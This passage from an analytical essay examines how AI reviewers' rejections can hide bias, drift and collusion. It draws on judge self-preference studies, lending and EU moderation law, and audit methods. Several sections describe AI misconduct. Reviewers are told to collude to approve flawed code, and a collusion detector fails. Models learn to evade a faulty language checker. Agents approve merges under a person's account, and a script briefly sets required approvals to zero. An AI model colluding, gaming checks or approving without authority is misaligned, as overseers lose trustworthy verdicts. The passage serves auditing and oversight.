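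Agents safely completed 60.8% of 102 tasks with hidden dangers under this system, compared with 17.6% when nothing checked their commands. But Wu and colleagues did not test the same approver without reasons, so how much the reasons helped is unknown. Much of the improvement must have come from the approver seeing what a command did before deciding whether to allow it.

A short reason still has to be specific. "Data loss, no backup" gave the agent something to fix, whereas "blocked" would have left it guessing. The short reason should also be part of the full one. If the author is told about a missing backup but the auditor's copy lists a different objection, the author will fix the wrong thing, and any appeal will be about a reason that did not decide the verdict.

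## How unexplained rejections can hide bias, drift and collusion

An auditor who has the full reason for a rejection can judge whether it was right, but some problems with a reviewer only appear across many decisions. A biased reviewer treats some authors or some kinds of work more harshly than others. A drifting reviewer rejects work that it would have passed a month earlier. Colluding reviewers put a shared aim ahead of the standard they are supposed to apply. If reviewers return only verdicts, all three problems can look like the ordinary rejection of poor work. Reasons help much more with some of these problems than with others.

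### Judges that favour their own answers

Models often review work by copies or relatives of themselves, as when one Codex agent decides on another's requests. A model might rate its own answers highly because they are better, so researchers can't just count how often it picks them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

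bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Bias here is the average rank the other judges gave an answer minus the rank its author gave it. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its author put it third, the bias is 2. The quality of the answer cancels out because everyone ranked the same text. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including some whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. The bias appeared with and without a scoring rubric and was slightly stronger when the judges did not see the authors' names.

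*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cruder comparison can easily misstate how much a judge favors its own model family. The researchers had four families of open models judge pairs of answers. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias toward their own family, 7.6 percentage points, and the other two families had biases of 3.4 and 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others had made Qwen seem biased by 16 points and Yi seem impartial, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest. Judges tended to prefer text that they found easier to predict. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%, though that does not prove that familiarity caused it.

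Some studies find no such bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference for any of the three models whose answers it examined. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models judge selections instead of written text, and the preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Judges scored a selection higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was someone else's, whether or not the label was true. Self-preference therefore seems common but not universal, and in written work it may depend partly on style.

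A reviewer may overlook faults in its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied tasks where software can settle each verdict, such as whether a program passes a particular test. GPT-5 judged the programs with 97% accuracy. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as one written by an unrelated model. The ratio was below two for most of the other 11 judges. On a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

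A reviewer can be accurate overall and still severely biased toward its own model's work, because that model's failures may be a small part of what it reviews. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 faulty programs, 50 by its own model and 950 by others. It wrongly passes 20 of its own model's programs (40%) and 19 of the others (2%), so its overall false acceptance rate is only 3.9%.

Other experiments have found similar bias. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, all six verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it wrongly accepted solutions by itself or its family, so the bias may not fade as models improve. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found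 that judges were less likely to call their own family's responses unacceptable, but the effect was modest and did not substantially change how the models compared.

In most of these cases the favoured work passes when it should fail. A rule that requires reasons only for rejections would not expose this, because the reviewer would not have to explain an approval. When the author is a model from another family, the rule does protect it against invented faults, but not against being rejected for real faults that the reviewer would have ignored in its own work.

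### True reasons and unequal strictness

Suppose two groups of authors, A and B, each submit 1,000 programs. In each group, 300 programs have the same minor flaw, such as a confusing variable name, and the rest have no flaws. The reviewer rejects flawed programs from group A four times as often as those from group B, and it correctly names the flaw in every rejection.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
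| Programs with the flaw | 300 | 300 |
| Rejected for the flaw | 240 | 60 |
| Passed despite the flaw | 60 | 240 |
| Share of all programs rejected | 24% | 6% |
| Rejections with a true reason | 100% | 100% |

Someone who checked all 300 rejections would find that every stated reason was true. The reviewer's overall error rates would also match those of an impartial reviewer that rejected half the flawed programs in each group, which would also be 300 in total. If the flaw is too minor to justify rejection, both reviewers have a false rejection rate of 15%, or 300 out of 2,000 sound programs. If the flaw does justify rejection, both have a false acceptance rate of 50%, or 300 out of 600 faulty programs. Someone would find the inequality only by separating the groups and checking the programs that passed for the same flaw.

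Reasons still help with this. Without them, group A's higher rejection rate could simply mean that its programs were worse. Because the reviewer named the flaw, an auditor can check for the same flaw in the programs the reviewer passed. The loan decisions described earlier had the same problem on a small scale, since the model rejected one application over a debt ratio it accepted in another.

### When a checker rejects everything

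Average error rates also hide how mistakes are spread across tasks. *VerifierBench* had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task.

One task was to submit a credit card application and record why a customer was closing an account. The model that wrote the checker listed the tools an agent could use, but left out a permitted tool that only looks up past disputes. All nine valid test solutions used that tool, and the checker rejected them for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", a change to the data that the task didn't require. This reason was specific and false, because looking up a dispute changes nothing. Anyone could have found the mistake by reading the public list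 of tools, and correcting it would have removed the stated objection to all nine solutions. Without a stated reason, the rejections would have suggested only that the task was hard.

The model had tried to test its checker, but its sample solution also left out the dispute lookup, and it never confirmed that any complete valid solution passed. In other cases, models confirmed that their checkers accepted one valid solution but never tried a different one. A checker that is far too strict can look secure. On tasks judged by their effect on a simulated system, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers blocked every deliberate attack but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

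Mistakes concentrated on certain tasks are much worse for the authors they affect than random mistakes are. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound work. The first makes its mistakes at random, so an author who submits three different sound versions has only a one in a thousand chance that all three are rejected. The second rejects everything on one task in ten, so an author with a randomly chosen task has a one in ten chance of three rejections, and an author with an affected task will be rejected however many versions they submit.

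### How models adapt to systematic rejection

During training, the models under review also adapt to the reviewer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer in English. At first, the checker rejected almost all the correct answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which stopped the language-detection software from classifying its answers as English. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic, but more slowly than with a correct checker.

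The checker's false rejection rate therefore fell sharply, although nobody had fixed the checker. An auditor who measured the rate late in training would see few mistakes, because the models had largely stopped writing answers that the checker would wrongly reject. By then, the evidence of bias was in how the models wrote. If the checker had returned "the answer is in English" with each rejection instead of only a zero, anyone who read a single rejection would have seen the problem.

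The models could adapt because a correct answer in another language still earned a reward. If a checker instead rejects everything in a domain, such as every answer to a geometry problem, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that domain. Egashira and colleagues describe this outcome but did not test it. In their experiments, systematic false rejections only delayed learning, while systematic false acceptances could limit or destroy it.

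They also found that a reviewer with fewer initial errors can be worse to train with. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Another accepted them only on one side, so it started with a lower error rate, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. This is probably because it rewarded the model for consistently guessing too high or too low. The equation from Rad and colleagues can't predict this because it assumes random errors.

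### New versions of the same reviewer

A reviewer's standard can also change because someone updates the model behind it. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave every model version the same instructions and the same papers, which were then under review at ICLR 2027, a major machine-learning conference.

| Earlier and later version | Papers | Accepted by earlier version | Accepted by later version |
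|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% |

No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, because only one paper's verdict changed when Guo reran each Opus version on a smaller sample. The two Opus versions also ranked 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. The main change was a higher standard for acceptance. Only about 24% of all the conference's initial human reviews favoured acceptance, so the earlier versions were probably too lenient and the later ones too strict. Instructions to accept roughly the top 30% did not fix this, because Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of papers in the smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

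The papers' text supported most of the weaknesses that the stricter version, Opus 5.5, identified. It listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version, Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6, or roughly 22 supported weaknesses per paper instead of 10. An author rejected by Opus 5.5 could check its reasons, find that most were true, and still not know that Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, would probably have accepted the paper.

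The reasons reflected part of the change. Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques and had models score each paper from the critique alone. The share of papers accepted was 35 percentage points lower with the later version's critiques than with the earlier version's, even when GPT-6.1 Sol did the scoring. A reader could therefore have noticed that the reviewer had become more demanding, but only by comparing both versions' critiques of the same paper.

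Newer versions of a judge can be more lenient than older ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open models scored machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4's average score was close to Gemma 3's only because its lower scores for weak proposals offset its higher scores for strong ones. The set of proposals ranked in the top 30% changed by 37% to 59%, depending on the model, although some of that change would have occurred if the same version had scored them twice.

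Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores were almost useless for telling good proposals from bad ones. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and when it only had to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. An auditor who checked only its reasons would have found a reviewer that seemed to understand the proposals, and would have missed the problem with its scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in the scores.

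A change in an AI reviewer can be mistaken for a change in the work it reviews. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that all five version changes he tested shifted essay scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed versions between two years could wrongly conclude that its students' writing had changed. Keeping the same version isn't always possible, since one provider restricted access to an older judge partway through the study. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes the same problem in running systems, where an unannounced update to a hosted judge can look like a decline in the work. If a company's reviewer suddenly rejects twice as many pull requests without giving reasons, its verdicts don't show whether the coding model got worse or the reviewer got stricter.

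### Prompts, history and changing criteria

Drift can occur even when the model stays the same. The program that ran Opus 4.6 had a system prompt that wasn't specific to reviewing papers. When Guo replaced it with a single line, the share of papers the model accepted fell from 82% to 57% on the smaller sample. The same replacement changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings, so a prompt edit that doesn't affect one version may affect another.

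A reviewer's grading may also change during a session. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok grade 50 student reports, either separately or one after another in the same conversation. Keeping the earlier gradings in the conversation changed the grades and the students' rankings. Separate grading also better identified the reports that human graders had marked lowest. This was a small test of one model, but it gives developers a reason to start a new session for each piece of work.

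Sometimes people change the standard deliberately. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs changes their minds about the criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users also added criteria after seeing outputs, often about formatting and readability. The study asks whether they had learned something about quality or were just reacting to the examples in front of them, in which case the new criteria might not suit the next batch of work.

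Revising criteria can still improve a reviewer. *RubricCraft* (2026) presents a method that tests a rubric against attempts at the task and repairs it. But identical work may get different verdicts before and after a repair. Teachers who revise a rubric midway can regrade earlier assignments. A company could do the same only if it had kept the rejected work.

Stated reasons reveal changes in a reviewer's criteria more easily than changes in the reviewer model itself. If a reviewer cites the rule it applied, a new rule becomes visible the first time it leads to a rejection, and the author can ask when it took effect. But after a model update, the reviewer may cite the same rule as before and apply it more strictly. "Insufficient tests" could then be an accurate reason for rejecting a change that would have passed a week earlier with the same tests.

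### Collusion to approve and collusion to reject

Collusion requires more than a shared bias. Two Qwen reviewers might both pass a faulty program by Qwen because its style is familiar, without pursuing any aim. They would be colluding if they worked together to pass it even though it failed the standard. Reviewers could also collude with an author, or coordinate to veto sound work.

AI reviewers have colluded in experiments to approve flawed work. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated boards of AI reviewers deciding whether to merge code. Each submission contained a flaw, such as a password written into the code, so the right decision was to request changes. In 504 runs, some reviewers received a secret instruction to get the code approved and a cover story that sounded like a reasonable engineering trade-off. In 316 of those runs, all the colluders voted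 to approve. The researchers told these models to collude, so the result shows that models can do it, not how often they would choose to. Mohsin and Rahman also cite reports of collusion that nobody requested, including among agents that review each other's work.

The colluders in this experiment always wanted approval, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about vetoes. The concern about vetoes rests on incentives, since reviewers with a shared aim might want to block work by a rival model or changes that would restrict what they can do. A single hostile reviewer can do this alone if one objection is enough to block a change, but reviewers have to coordinate if a majority decides. Wrongful vetoes, like other false rejections, would be easy to miss, so not having seen one would be weak evidence that they don't happen.

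Requiring checkable grounds would make it harder for reviewers to collude on a veto, because they would have to find a real fault. But most work has minor faults, so they could often reject a rival's work for those and pass the same faults elsewhere, as in the example of the two groups. The veto would look like ordinary strictness unless someone examined the work they approved.

The requirement is even less effective against collusive approvals if reviewers can approve without comment. In 52% of the collusion attempts in the code-review experiment, no colluder publicly argued for approval before the vote, so a reader of the discussion would have found no argument to refute. Making reviewers state what they checked before approving would at least produce claims that an auditor could test. If a reviewer claimed to have checked for exposed passwords and the code contained one, the auditor would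 have reason to question the approval.

### Honest reviewers that appear to collude

Honest reviewers can appear to collude if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound programs, and a majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will wrongly reject 2.8% of sound programs. If all three run on the same model and make identical mistakes, this rises to 10%. An auditor who assumed independence would see more than three times as many wrongful majority rejections as expected and might suspect collusion.

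Looking inside the models doesn't necessarily show whether they are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that flags abnormal internal activity in a model, and tested it on simulated committees. Some members refused instructions to collude, and others used a private channel to coordinate for an honest purpose.

| Committee members | Share the detector flagged |
|---|---|
| Received the instruction and colluded | 88% |
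| Received the instruction and refused | 85% |
| Coordinated privately for an honest purpose | 76% |
| Received no special instruction | 19% |

The detector mostly responded to what the members had been exposed to and hardly distinguished those that colluded from those that refused. A company that suspended every reviewer the detector flagged would lose most of those that had behaved well under pressure.

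The votes themselves can also mislead. In the committee experiment, honest members rarely chose the option the colluders wanted, so a vote for it revealed successful collusion almost every time. In code review, honest boards sometimes approved flawed code too, so the same test caught only 15% of collusion when the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of honest runs.

Specific reasons can help clear honest reviewers of suspected collusion. If three reviewers reject a program and all cite the same failing input, anyone can run the program on that input. If the program fails, the fault explains why they agreed. If it doesn't, all three made the same mistake, and an auditor can look for its source in their common model or prompt before accusing them.

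## What mandatory reasons have achieved in lending and content moderation

A rule that AI reviewers must give reasons could make them more accountable, or it could lead them to attach stock phrases to the same rejections. Two legal duties offer some evidence. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision, and online platforms in the European Union must explain why they removed or restricted someone's content. In both fields, software makes many of the decisions.

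### Reasons for refusing a loan

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, applicants refused credit have had a right to the lender's specific principal reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, because neither statement gives a specific reason.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the purposes behind the rule. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their applications or correct mistakes in their records.

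In *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The law therefore requires a faithful reason but accepts a category label, which is only the second of the five levels of reason.

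### How lenders draw reasons from a score

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. The official interpretation accepts two methods of choosing reasons, along with any other that gives similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 170 and an applicant scores 125:

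| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 85 | 25 |
| Use of credit limits | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 30 | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 125 | 175 | 50 | 208 | 83 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects use of credit limits and length of credit history. The second selects use of credit limits and payment history. Both notices would be accurate, but the first is more useful. An applicant who raised their scores on the first notice's two factors to the level of applicants who barely passed would reach 170 points and qualify. Doing the same for the second notice's factors would bring the total to only 155.

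Complex models are harder to explain because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The method starts with an approved applicant's profile and switches the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the change each factor makes to the score. The factors with the largest averages become the reasons given for the refusal.

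In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the lender had the figure for use of credit limits wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. But the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

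Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help doesn't solve the problem. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would count in the ranking. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to decide what a notice is for before they can decide which reasons belong in it.

A language model can turn the results of such methods into a much fuller notice than the law requires. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that a system had put an applicant's credit risk at 70%, when approval required 25% or less. It listed the loan's length as the main reason, since the applicant wanted 48 months and approved applicants averaged around 18, and added that the applicant's credit history had counted in their favour. The explanation matched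 the calculated contributions exactly, but as with the benefit denials in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, that doesn't show that acting on it would have won approval.

Mandatory lending notices make lenders work out reasons they might otherwise never have produced. There is little direct evidence about what applicants do with those notices, including how many have used the reasons to correct an error or obtain a loan.

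### Which lending rules still stand

The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately describe the lender's actual reasons.

The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with 65 others. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it explained that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and was cutting back its own enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that the agency did not dispute the content of the guidance. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so lenders with complex models still have to give accurate reasons, although the CFPB is less likely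 to take action if they don't.

Regulation B changed in July 2026. As the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the change removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a group, even unintentionally. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination remain. Lenders must therefore still explain individual decisions, but a rule that addressed patterns across many decisions is gone. This combination is unfortunate because lenders, like AI reviewers, can give accurate reasons and still treat people unequally.

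The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has also changed its guidance. In April, the OCC (2026) rescinded its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. In November, it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which the current administration calls "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework covers credit decisions but sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

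The advocacy group Better Markets says the OCC's AI guidance for banks ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). In the credit-limit example, this would let the applicant find the wrong figure even though the notice left it out.

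### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more detail than US lending law. Under Article 17, a company that hosts content must send a statement of reasons to anyone whose content or account it restricts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the territory it covers and how long it lasts
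- the facts and circumstances the company relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the law or contract term it applied, and why the content falls under it
- clear information about how to seek redress

A statement that fully met these requirements would give the user a definite claim to dispute. But the Act requires only that the statement be as precise and specific as "reasonably possible", and Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) observe in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that no benchmark defines what that means. The companies that must provide the statements largely decide how much detail is enough.

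Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed about 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. Each entry follows a form with 35 fields, one of which is a mandatory category chosen from a list of 17. Fourteen of the categories name a kind of harmful or illegal content, such as violence, and the other three are catch-alls. The database leaves out the content itself for privacy, so researchers can't check whether a stated ground was true.

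### Stock phrases in the database

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the database had improved transparency somewhat, but that its structure left platforms a lot of discretion. According to Ranucci and colleagues, Kaushal and colleagues estimated that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. The statements are usually generic, although a platform relying on its own terms could cite the exact clause the user broke.

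Other studies that Ranucci and colleagues collect describe the same pattern. Platforms seldom filled in the optional fields for extra detail, and their free-text explanations were often formulaic and machine-generated. In one analysis, nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, but the depth of their explanations did not differ correspondingly. The cause could be stricter rules, different content or different ways of counting, and readers can't tell which from a category label. Even after the EU introduced common reporting templates, platforms continued to follow different procedures.

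Ranucci and colleagues blame the form as well as the more obvious cause, platforms' reluctance to comply. The form's catch-all category for "other" breaches of a platform's terms includes nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, all of which overlap with more specific categories. Any post that breaks a platform's rule on violence also breaks its terms, so both labels are true, and the form doesn't specify which to use. A company worried about enforcement may well prefer the vaguer label.

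To test this, Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents, covering 31 services, into the 17 categories. The model had no legal risk to avoid, but it still assigned the catch-all more often than any other category, in 21.4% of cases. This is weak evidence, because a human annotator agreed with only 12% of the catch-all labels in a small sample. The overlap in the form is better evidence that design contributes to the problem.

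A platform's rules can also limit how specific its reasons are. Ranucci and colleagues discuss another study, in which researchers matched TikTok's statements to the closest clauses in its terms and found that both were often very broad. Ranucci and colleagues recommend more mandatory fields, but these would help less if platforms fill them with clauses that cover almost anything.

### Appeals and the right to an explanation

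The Digital Services Act pairs mandatory reasons with a right to appeal. Users can complain to the platform, which can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and can also go to an independent dispute body or a court. A reversal doesn't show that the statement of reasons helped, since a user who received only a vague notice can still ask for human review. To measure how much the reasons help, researchers would have to compare appeals against similar decisions, some explained in detail and others only vaguely.

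The EU's AI Act contains a broader but less detailed right. *Record Sufficiency* describes Article 86 as letting people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems obtain an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The right was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission later proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 doesn't list what an explanation must contain, as Article 17 does, so "main elements" could be interpreted as loosely as "reasonably possible".

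### What carries over to AI reviewers

These duties protect people who can't get a loan or who lose an account. They suffer a real setback and have a claim to know why, even if the average error rate is low. A model has no such claim when a reviewer rejects its program, but the reasons still matter because they help the developers who need working code, the users who depend on it and the auditors who supervise the reviewer. Unlike a lender, a developer can therefore drop the reasons without wronging anyone if nobody would use them, as in a training run that keeps only the score.

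Appeals in lending also work differently from appeals against an AI reviewer. A loan applicant may know something the lender doesn't, such as that a debt on their record belongs to someone else, and the notice prompts them to mention it. The lender usually can't discover its mistake by itself, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. A developer or a second reviewer can still run a rejected program to test the stated reason, even if the model that wrote the program has accepted the rejection or no longer exists.

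That makes the mistakes in the European database easier to avoid. A company can usually store rejected code with the reason for rejecting it, as long as it protects any customer data, so an auditor can compare the two. It can also choose which fields to require. If the only required field is a category, the reviewer can comply by writing "logic error" every time. A required field for an input that makes the code fail would be harder to fill with a stock phrase.

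With AI reviewers, however, invented faults may be a greater danger than vague reasons. Platforms have reasons to keep their statements short, including the cost of writing them and the legal risk of being specific. A language model can write a detailed reason at almost no cost and has no legal liability of its own, so requiring detail may lead it to add many details, including faults that don't exist. Lending law requires reasons to be accurate as well as specific, and a company that copied only the demand for detail would omit the more important requirement.

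## How to audit a reviewer's pattern of rejections

A company that stores rejected work with the reasons for rejecting it can check each reason and also look for bias, drift and collusion across many decisions. To find these patterns, it needs a record of every verdict, a way to test the reviewer, and enough cases to tell a pattern from chance.

### What to record

Suppose a reviewer rejects the faulty greatest-common-divisor function. A useful record would look something like this:

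| Field | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The exact version of the function, with its task | Review it again |
| Author | Model A | Compare authors |
| Reviewer | Model B, September version | Look for drift after an update |
| Prompt | The full instructions | Find out whether an edit changed the verdicts |
| Decided by | Model B, with no person involved | Know whose judgment it was |
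| Verdict | Reject | Count rejections |
| Coded ground | Wrong output | Count complaints of the same kind |
| Witness | gcd(18, 12) returns 12 | Check the ground |
| Later outcome | The author fixed the loop, and the new version passed | Find rejections that someone reversed or ignored |

The coded ground comes from a fixed list, so an auditor can count how often the reviewer uses each ground. If the company kept only the code, nobody could check it against the work, just as nobody can check a category in the EU's moderation database against the content. The record also has to include accepted work, because an auditor can only detect unequal strictness by finding accepted work with the same flaw as rejected work.

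*Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't show which version she approved or under which policy. What happens after a verdict also matters, because the system may ignore it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows in n8n, an automation tool, that carried out a protected action after a person had rejected it. If a second reviewer changes a verdict, the company should keep both verdicts. The system in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) stores the original judgment, the correction and the reason for the correction.

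The reviewer shouldn't be the only source for the record of its decisions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent's log listed three emails but an independent gateway recorded four. A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, proposes audit records that link what a user wanted, what the user delegated, what someone authorized and what the agent did.

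### Approvals under a person's name

A record can easily leave out who made a decision, and *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes what can happen when it does. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a security controls audit and wanted to show that someone other than its author had approved each change. But Manji was running many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code at once, which acted through Manji's GitHub account.

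Manji compared GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of those sessions. From October 3 to 16, the company merged 263 changes into its main branch, not counting automatic dependency updates. Every one had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji. Of those 71, 57 also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on the change. An auditor would have concluded that one person had checked another's work, although there may have been no person involved.

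Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. The company therefore can't find out whether anyone looked at the changes behind the 71 approvals. If rejections were recorded the same way, an auditor comparing human and AI reviewers would count the agents' rejections as human, and any bias in them would look like Manji's.

The audit also found problems that the approvals alone did not reveal. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. On October 1, another script recorded four changes as having passed their tests, although three had failed and the fourth's test had not started. Later in the month, an engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone correct a figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged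 without the correction. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so an auditor who started much later would have had far less evidence.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals and denying agents access to the protection settings. An agent's note about who decided is not independent evidence. The company has not yet tested most of these measures, and the study covers one team of three people, audited by its own lead. But any team whose agents share people's accounts could have the same gap in its records.

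### Six tests and what they can detect

With a good record, a team can compare rejection rates between authors or over time. A difference in rates might only mean that the work differed, so the team also needs tests that hold the work constant or check whether it was sound.

| Test | Bias | Drift | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant sound work | Against the kinds of work planted | Yes, if repeated | Vetoes, unless the reviewers recognize the plants |
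| Rewrite answers | Against formats or wording | Yes, if repeated | Only if reviewers rely on a phrase or style that the rewrite removes |
| Swap the stated author | If the reviewer relies on the label | Only a change in that bias | If the reviewers rely on the label |
| Take second readings | Between authors or kinds of work | Yes, if the readers' standard stays the same | If the reader is outside the group |
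| Track overturned appeals | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | If someone outside the group decides |
| Re-run a fixed set | Only a change in it | Yes | Only if it began between runs |

None of these tests can separate collusion from a bias that several reviewers happen to share. They can show which verdicts need explaining.

### Planting sound work

A team can put work it believes is sound into the reviewer's normal queue and count how much of it the reviewer rejects, but the team may be wrong about the work. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model flagged 12 of 74 packages of scientific results that were supposed to be clean, and 8 of the flags were right. Most of those 8 packages misstated which inputs a program had used. Someone should therefore read the reviewer's reason for each rejection before counting it as a mistake, as Farrag did with the supposedly correct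 programs in the code-review benchmark.

Planted items may also be too easy. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) had models look for errors in the rules that a software project gives its coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the errors the researcher had planted but only 50% of the real ones. Planting correct work could also make a reviewer look better than it is, since a reviewer that accepts every textbook function might still reject a correct but unusual solution. Changes that have run for months without trouble are probably better to plant, especially if they solve similar problems in different ways.

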